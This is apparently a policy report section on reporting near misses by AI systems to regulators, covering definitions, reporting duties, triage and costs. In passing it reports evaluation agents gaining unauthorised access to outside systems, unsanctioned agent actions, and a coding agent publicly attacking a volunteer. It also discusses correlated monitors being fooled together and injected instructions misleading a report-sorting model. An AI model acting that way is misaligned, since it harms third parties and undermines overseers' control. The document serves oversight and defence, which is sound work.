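Wei and Heim write that the vast majority of safety incidents are near misses, and they cite two figures from healthcare. In a 2016 hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A 2001 estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harm events. Wei and Heim suggest that near misses may be similarly valuable for AI if the proportions are similar.

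The two figures are far apart. The hospital study found 82 harmless reports for every 18 or so harmful ones, or fewer than five to one. But it counted reports, and people are more likely to report an event that hurt someone. If staff reported 90% of the harmful events and 2% of the harmless ones, the 18 harmful reports would represent 20 events and the 82 harmless reports 4,100, a ratio of about 200 to one. The reports are consistent with either ratio, so nobody can choose between them without knowing how many events of each kind went unreported.

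The best-known ratio comes from industry. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Frank Bird's 1969 study put the figure at 600 near misses for each serious injury. Bird took the injuries from company reports but the near misses from interviews with workers, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Medical writers borrowed heavily from industrial safety, and the hospital figure of 300 may come partly from Heinrich. A much-cited medical article by Barach and Small, published in 2000, gave a range of three to 300, which is too wide to be useful for prediction.

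Safety specialists have criticised the fixed ratios for decades. Fred Manuele, an American safety engineer, pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records have not survived. A more important criticism is that minor and major accidents often have different causes, so reducing one need not reduce the other. Between 2009 and 2023 the recorded rate of non-fatal injury and illness in American private industry fell by about a third, while the rate of deaths at work hardly changed. BP's injury rates were falling before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken those rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

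Wei and Heim cite a 1999 study for the view that reducing near misses can also reduce harm events. This is plausible when the near misses and the harm events have the same cause. In the NRC's example, the wrong lubricant that seized one pump would have seized the backup too, so removing it prevented a real accident. But a chatbot's 10,000 blocked insults are almost no evidence of whether an agent will escape from a test. A regulator that multiplied a count of AI near misses by a ratio from hospitals or factories would get a meaningless forecast. Regulators can still use near misses to find particular faults without such a ratio.

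Trends in near misses are also hard to interpret, for the same reasons as other counts of reports. Abraham and colleagues treat self-driving cars as a rare case with better data, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. For most AI products, nobody outside the company even knows how much people use them.

### Nobody can report what nobody has found

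A report-if-in-doubt rule has no effect on events that nobody has noticed, and near misses are easy to overlook. A company often learns of a harm event because a patient gets worse or a customer complains. A near miss usually has no victim, so the company has to look for it. Sidhu and colleagues note that industries with mature safety systems formally search for near misses as part of their monitoring, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

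In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs (a run is one attempt by a model at a test task) and found three cases of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Spot checks would probably have missed them. If each access took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 14,000 would have had a 27% chance.

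Neither a report-if-in-doubt rule nor a higher fine for not reporting could have produced these disclosures, because Anthropic did not know about the cases before the review. There were also more than three cases, since Anthropic's later, wider search found the false murder tip.

Other searches have produced very different numbers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an account from the UK's AI Security Institute, also published in July 2026, of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. This doesn't show that agents misbehave more often in the British tests than in Anthropic's, because Anthropic's three cases were break-ins, while "unsanctioned action" covers lesser events, and the tests themselves differed. The British figures also show that one run can contain more than one event,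 so a law that requires a report for each event would need to define an event.

A company that reports no near misses may have safe models, or it may not have looked for any. Abraham and her colleagues call an empty record "absence of evidence" rather than evidence that no near misses occurred. Regulators could distinguish these cases by asking each company how many runs it searched, what it searched for and how many near misses it found. A report of zero would be reassuring if the company had searched 140,000 runs, but if it had searched none, the regulator should ask it to search.

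### Three ways to draw the line

The American agencies' October guidance defines near misses by foreseeable risk, counting an event only if the risk of a control incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. This definition can cover events that nobody has thought of yet, but it requires a judgement about something that did not happen. Two engineers may honestly disagree about that judgement, and a company can exploit the disagreement. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, under vague requirements, told NHTSA that the problems it had identified were not safety-related. One carmaker later recalled its cars for those same problems.

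In nuclear power, the NRC makes this judgement more precisely. For selected events, it calculates the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a "precursor" if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. The calculation relies on detailed models of how a reactor accident unfolds. AI has no accepted model of this kind, so applying a similar threshold would mean guessing the probability.

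One way to judge a near miss is by the state of the safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events, which runs from 1 to 7, does this in part. An event at a power plant that harmed nobody can still rate 3 if no safety provisions remained. Suppose an AI agent has three independent safeguards against sending files to an outside server, and each fails once in 100 attempts. All three fail together once in a million attempts. If the first stops the agent, the other two remain. If the first two fail and only the third stops it, the attempt had a one in 100 chance of succeeding by the time it reached the third, and the company should probably report it.

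The rule should depend on how many safeguards were left, not on how many failed. A company with a single safeguard could never report an event in which two failed, so a rule that counted failures would require the least reporting from the companies with the weakest protection. A rule based on the safeguards left would also cover the triage ranking that nobody read, since only luck kept that error from reaching the patient.

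Counting safeguards assumes that they fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. If two monitors are copies of the same model, a trick that fools one will probably fool the other. If each fails once in 100 attempts, both might fail together almost that often, rather than the once in 10,000 expected if they were independent. The company would then effectively have one safeguard. Companies could also list trivial checks as safeguards to avoid the threshold. A regulator would need to know how each company's defences work before it could apply the rule.

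A rule could define near misses by listing types of event, such as an agent connecting to a system outside its permitted scope, an agent disabling its own log, or staff using an emergency stop. Congressman Moran's bill has such a list, though with broader entries. As in aviation, staff could recognise listed events quickly, but the list would miss new kinds of failure.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of agent failures, offers a useful model for the form that would go with such a list. It has separate fields for the type of event, whether anyone suffered the reported consequence, and how independently the agent acted. A demonstration of an attack counts as having no realised impact, even on a live system, unless it affected a real party. A company could fill in the event type on day one and correct the impact field if a victim appeared later, so it would not have to withdraw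 a near-miss report and file an incident report instead.

For AI agents, a list of events seems the best starting point, with the safeguard test as a catch-all for events not on it. A definition based on foreseeable risk is better suited to voluntary guidance, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Chatbots make too many individual errors for any of these definitions to work well, so periodic counts make more sense for them.

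### A duty, a voluntary channel or both

GovAI proposes that mandatory reporting include near misses. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reports. Under the proposal, developers would also have to plan how to fix the failures, with checks that they do so, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. The EU doesn't require developers to share such lessons routinely, so one company can repeat a mistake that another has already reported.

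The main argument for a duty to report is that companies have little to gain by volunteering a fault that nobody else knows about. Voluntary reporting in aviation has some advantages that AI lacks. Wei and Heim point out that the FAA runs some of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry, and that AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing. Few railways joined the scheme modelled on aviation's, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

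The threat of a fine may do little to enforce a duty to report near misses, because a regulator will seldom discover one that a company has hidden. A vague duty with a large fine might instead lead companies to report every trivial error, as banks do with unusual transactions.

A voluntary channel can accept vague accounts, since nobody risks a penalty by misjudging the definition. It can also take reports from users, outside researchers and employees, who have no legal duty to report and may see things that the company does not. According to Wei and Heim, there is agreement in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, because it caused no harm. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. Physicians who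 say this might not do so in practice, but the result is consistent with experience in aviation.

A company's own managers can also stop near misses from being reported. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for easy-to-use internal reporting channels, protection for staff who raise concerns, and routines for turning their reports into new tests, redesigned interfaces and better instructions for operators. A hospital could do this for its triage model without waiting for a law. If nurses could flag a strange ranking with one click, the hospital would learn of many errors that never delayed anyone's treatment.

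An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes a national near-miss register. Australia's AI Safety Institute would keep it, publish recurring lessons and alert regulators to patterns that cross sectors. Existing regulators would set the reporting thresholds in their own fields, so no single definition would have to cover every field. A health regulator could decide that a ranking wrong by two levels counts as a near miss, and a financial regulator could set its threshold as a sum of money.

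Mandatory and voluntary reporting can work together if the mandatory duty is narrow. Companies would have to report a short list of serious near misses, such as an agent entering an outside system or getting past all but the last safeguard, and could report anything else voluntarily. The duty would leave out some early warnings, but regulators could enforce it by checking companies' logs for the listed events.

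### Which countries' rules cover near misses

Almost no AI law covers near misses. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI, as of 30 July 2026, in 20 jurisdictions that regulate AI but host no frontier developer. The sample included the EU but not the United States or China. They found no duty to report near misses. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Their paper is a working draft, but the finding matches an earlier comparison of the AI Act with SB 53 by Gomez and colleagues.

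SB 53 is a partial exception, because a model that deceives its developer can be reportable before it harms anyone. China may be another. Wei and Heim describe an August 2023 Chinese regulation that requires generative AI providers to report any "illegal content" to the government. Under that description, a chatbot's illegal answer could be reportable even if nobody acted on it, although the purpose is more to control content than to learn from failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU and American states as of May 2026, while Wei and Heim include China and South Korea. They probably disagree because they count different things as incidents.

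The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a larger survey, covering 24 countries, including the United States and China. It finds that six have relatively stable arrangements for "risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing", but a country can reach that level without covering near misses. It needs only an official channel, a legal duty to report AI incidents and evidence that officials have handled some. A country that leaves out near misses can even get the top rating, provided that officials have responded to incidents recorded in public databases. The survey checked each country for near-miss coverage, but its published results combine the answers with the other criteria and do not name the countries that have it.

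Laws on particular products require companies to report more near misses than the AI laws do. Under the European medical device rules, the manufacturer of a triage model would probably have to report a wrong ranking that a nurse caught in time. If a general-purpose chatbot wrongly advised a feverish patient to wait until morning to seek care, its developer would probably not have to report the error unless she was harmed.

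## How a regulator can sort more reports than it can investigate

A duty to report near misses and doubtful events is useful only if the regulator can pick out the reports that matter. That depends on how many people read the reports and how they choose between them.

### Who reads the reports

The EU's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Other counts of the people who supervise the most powerful models are similar. Stan (2026) gives 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in Dagens PS, cites researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate of about 35. The Dagens PS article says the work will probably need more than 150 people.

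In late July the Commission announced 38 additional people, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article from the end of September that still puts the safety unit at about 40 people. The 38 may be those same people, or they may not have started work by then.

The Commission sent its safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, so the forty officials work out to about four per company. Those officials also evaluate models and check safety documents. The AI Office had €46.5 million in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does not enforce any law, started with £100 million.

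The AI Office has not published a count of the incident reports it receives, and it may not know how many incidents there have been. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November 2026 that companies do report incidents but her officials have no overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). They had learned of some cases from the press. The office therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. It also has a confidential tool for whistleblowers and another for people who use AI products, so some reports will come from outside the companies.

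National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office enforces them for systems that a model's developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities have no Article 73 reports to sort yet, because the reporting duty does not apply until December 2027.

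California's Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have published how many people staff its AI portal, and its first annual summary is not due until January 2027. American agencies have no common procedure for sorting AI reports. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and information sharing as future work.

### From the first form to closure

Suppose a regulator receives three reports about the hospital's triage model in one week, one each from the hospital, the software company and a nurse.

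The first form determines how much a regulator can do with the reports it receives. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft template initially collects what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report. The OECD's form collects detailed causal categories immediately. Sidhu and colleagues think some facts, such as the number of people harmed, may be better left for a later form, but they also warn that open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative answers. They mention letting the reporter mark a date as known, estimated or unknown. This would help reporters who are unsure, and a regulator could add the same options to every field.

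An officer then has to spot that the three reports describe one event. Merging duplicates can save a lot of work, since the AI Incident Database's 5,300 reports describe only 1,200 incidents, according to Abraham and colleagues. For self-driving cars, 565 reports describe only 75 incidents. These are mostly news stories, so companies' reports would probably overlap less. Merging too eagerly is also a risk, because if two hospitals report the same wrong ranking on the same day, the second report may look like a duplicate when it is evidence that the fault has spread.

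The regulator can then score each report for severity. Gomez and colleagues use a five-level scale and treat level four, "severe", as the point for escalation. Their tests exposed two weaknesses. An incident that reached level three in several categories of harm never reached level four, because the scale cannot combine categories. Scores based only on past harm also missed potential harm. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated two or three, but it could have been four or five if criminals had found the database first. An officer could record two scores, one for the harm so far and one for the harm that could follow if nobody acts.

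### Grouping small incidents by cause

The EU's financial sector already has a rule for small incidents that keep recurring. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT failures at banks and other financial firms, firms must report major incidents. Gomez and colleagues list some of the thresholds:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
- more than 24 hours' duration
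- two or more member states affected
- a financial impact above €100,000

In most cases an incident has to pass at least two thresholds to count as major. Under the Commission's detailed rules, incidents that are each too small to report count as one major incident if they happened at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the thresholds. Firms must check for such groups every month.

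Suppose a bank's payment app fails four times in five months, and each failure lasts seven hours and costs €30,000. No single failure passes either threshold, but together they last 28 hours and cost €120,000, so the bank has to report them. The word "apparent" is useful in doubtful cases because the bank cannot wait for proof that the four failures had the same cause.

Gomez and colleagues include a similar step in their framework for AI. They group incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context of use, with a different time window for each kind of group. The Grok deepfakes counted as severe because they were grouped in this way.

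Copying DORA exactly would not be enough for AI, because under DORA a bank groups only its own incidents. If two software companies have built products on the same faulty language model, neither sees the whole problem. Only the regulator or the model's developer could connect the cases, so the first form needs a field for the product's underlying model.

### Deciding what to escalate

In the rest of the framework, an official applies a series of tests in order, first asking whether AI was a causal factor and whether the law excludes the field. Three kinds of event then get top priority even if nobody has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require notification of even a single case of smallpox. For everything else, the official considers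 the pattern, the harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be undone, and whether the event was a revealing near miss.

Gomez and colleagues applied the tests to ten incidents:

| Outcome | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate, because countries need to coordinate | 5 | A state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude; the Grok deepfakes |
| Alert, to share information or offer help | 2 | The Moltbook database; a coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work |
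| Discard | 3 | An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; military targeting software |

The same team designed the tests and chose the incidents, and other assessors might have judged some of those incidents differently. The tests were also meant for international escalation, so a national regulator would want a lower threshold.

The ricin case is the most relevant to doubt. The police had stopped the alleged plot, but nobody had confirmed whether the accused had used AI. Discarding the case makes sense if the regulator is only deciding whether to alert other governments that day. But a regulator with a report-if-in-doubt rule will receive many reports like this, and discarding them all because the link to AI is unproven would defeat the rule's purpose. The regulator needs a fourth outcome, "hold", for reports that could matter if the link is confirmed or a similar case arrives.

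The regulator should then send the reporter a short reply with a reference number and the outcome. This would take little effort and would give companies the feedback that banks seldom get. The regulator should also record why it closed each report, such as confirmed, retracted or cause never established, so that officials can later find the unexplained cases.

### Making doubtful reports cheap

A regulator can keep a report-if-in-doubt rule and still reduce what each doubtful report costs. The first form could ask only six questions:

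- which model and version was involved
- what happened
- when it happened
- whether the same version is still running elsewhere
- what the company has done about it
- how likely the company thinks it is that the model contributed

The fourth answer helps most with sorting, because it shows whether anyone else is still at risk.

The sixth answer could put the report into a separate "uncertain" category, which officers would read last. This would avoid most of the crowding in the earlier example of a regulator that can investigate 80 events. A company might label a serious event uncertain to keep it at the back of the queue, but an inspector could check the company's recorded estimate.

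Companies can report minor events in monthly batches. For some harms, a rate is more informative than a list. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A regulator could not sort that many individual reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies monitor such rates continuously and escalate abnormal changes, as financial firms do with fraud losses. If the threshold were 0.08%, for example, OpenAI would have to report when roughly 70,000 more people than usual showed these signs in a week. Regulators would first have to define the categories, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. They would also have to check the baselines, since a company that sets its own can make it too lenient.

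Doubtful reports could also close automatically, for example if no officer has asked a question and no matching report has arrived within 60 days. They would stay in the database, as retracted notifications do at the NRC, and a later match would reopen them. The law would have to state that automatic closure does not mean the regulator found the event harmless, or a company could use the closure as a defence in court.

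Companies should be able to retract an honest report without penalty. The regulator could still ask for a one-sentence explanation, and it should check a random sample of retractions and batched events against the companies' logs. A company that hid a serious event in a batch could lose the right to send batches.

### Sorting by machine

Language models could do much of the first reading of reports. Abraham and colleagues used a tool built on a language model to classify all 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm. Deciding which new incidents can wait is harder than classifying old ones for research, because a mistake is more likely to leave a fault uncorrected.

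In 2023, Tikayat Ray and colleagues gave ChatGPT aviation incident reports from NASA's reporting system and asked which human factors, such as fatigue or distraction, had contributed. Of the factors it named, 61% matched those NASA's analysts had recorded. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the analysts may have missed some factors, so the figure is better read as a reason to test current models than as their error rate.

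An older Australian study shows how such errors affect triage. In 2017 Wang, Coiera and colleagues trained software, of a simpler kind than a language model, to sort hospital incident reports by severity. On data with a realistic mix of cases, it caught about 83% of the most severe incidents, but only 7% to 11% of the reports it marked as most severe belonged in that category. If 1,000 reports included ten such incidents and the same rates applied, officers who read only the marked reports would read between about 75 and 120 and miss roughly two of the ten. That would cut their reading by about nine-tenths, but one of the missed incidents could be the first sign of a widespread fault.

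Software may miss the reports that regulators most need, because a new kind of failure doesn't fit any existing category. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

Random checks help, but they can easily miss a new kind of failure. Suppose software sets aside 8,000 reports as unimportant, and eight of them describe the same new failure. An officer who reads a random 5% has only a 34% chance of seeing any of the eight. The regulator could also have the software pick out the reports that least resemble earlier ones, or group the set-aside reports by cause before anyone samples them. Grouping might make the eight reports show up as a cluster.

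AI incident reports will often include transcripts of what an agent read and wrote. If hidden instructions in a web page misled the agent, the same text could mislead the model that sorts the report. The sorting model may also come from a company the regulator supervises. Both are reasons to let software set the order in which people read reports but leave any decision to discard one to an officer.

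### What a broad duty costs: CIRCIA

The best-documented official estimate of these costs comes from American cybersecurity. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in fields such as energy, finance and healthcare to report a significant cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. In April 2024 CISA, the agency in charge, proposed detailed rules. It expected them to cover about 316,000 organisations, produce about 210,000 reports and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion.

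That comes to roughly $12,400 per report, of which the government pays about $5,700. At an assumed rate of $100 per hour, the government's share would cover 57 hours of an official's time. Replacing the invented $5,000 cost per report in the second section with $12,400 would raise the break-even probability from 0.5% to about 1.2%, which is still very low.

These averages overstate the cost of one more report, partly because the government's share includes systems and outreach. Industry's largest cost was learning about the rule, followed by preserving data and records. Organisations have to read the rule even if they never report anything, and CISA expected fewer reports over the whole period than there were organisations covered. Covering many organisations can therefore cost more than asking a few of them for many reports.

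Business groups objected that the proposal covered too many companies and too many minor incidents, demanded too much information within 72 hours, and duplicated other reporting duties. Some members of Congress who had worked on the law agreed that the scope was too wide. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline Congress had set for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

CIRCIA also includes protections that would suit doubtful AI reports. Governments generally may not use information obtained solely from a report to take enforcement action against the company, and nobody can sue a company merely for reporting. The company's duty to send updates ends when it tells CISA that the incident is over and resolved.

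### An estimate for one AI company

The following estimate covers one year at an imaginary large AI company. The strict rule requires a report only if serious harm has occurred and the company's system probably caused it. The broad rule also covers near misses and any serious harm for which the company cannot rule out its system as the cause.

| Source of reports | Assumption | Strict rule | Broad rule |
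|---|---|---|---|
| Agents breaking into outside systems during tests | 1 million test runs, all searched; one break-in per 47,000 runs; no serious harm | 0 | 21 |
| Lesser uninstructed actions by agents | Ten for each break-in; no serious harm | 0 | 210 |
| Complaints of serious harm, system probably the cause | 2% of 2,000 complaints | 40 | 40 |
| Complaints of serious harm, system cannot be ruled out | 30% of 2,000 complaints | 0 | 600 |
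| Complaints of serious harm, clearly unrelated | 68% of 2,000 complaints | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **871** |

The break-in rate comes from the three cases that Anthropic found in about 140,000 runs, and other companies' tests may give a different rate. All the other numbers are invented, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The number of complaints matters most. With 10,000 complaints instead of 2,000, the strict rule would produce 200 reports and the broad rule 3,431. If the company searched only 100,000 of its test runs, the broad total would fall to 663 without the company becoming any safer. Reporting the 210 lesser actions in monthly batches would reduce them to 12 filings.

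Ten such companies would send the AI Office about 400 reports a year under the strict rule and 8,700 under the broad one. If an officer spent an hour on each, the broad rule would occupy between five and six full-time staff, or about one in seven people in the safety unit. Another five people could carry out 40 investigations a year at 200 hours each. The office could therefore read every report but would investigate fewer than one in 200. At CISA's average of $5,700 per report, the 8,700 reports would cost about $50 million a year, nearly the AI Office's entire 2025 budget. A short form and good sorting could keep the real cost much closer to that of the five or six staff.

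National authorities will have a harder job than the AI Office, because many more companies sell high-risk systems than train frontier models. If 1,000 providers in one country each sent ten reports a year, that country's authority would have more reports than the AI Office and probably fewer specialists to read them.
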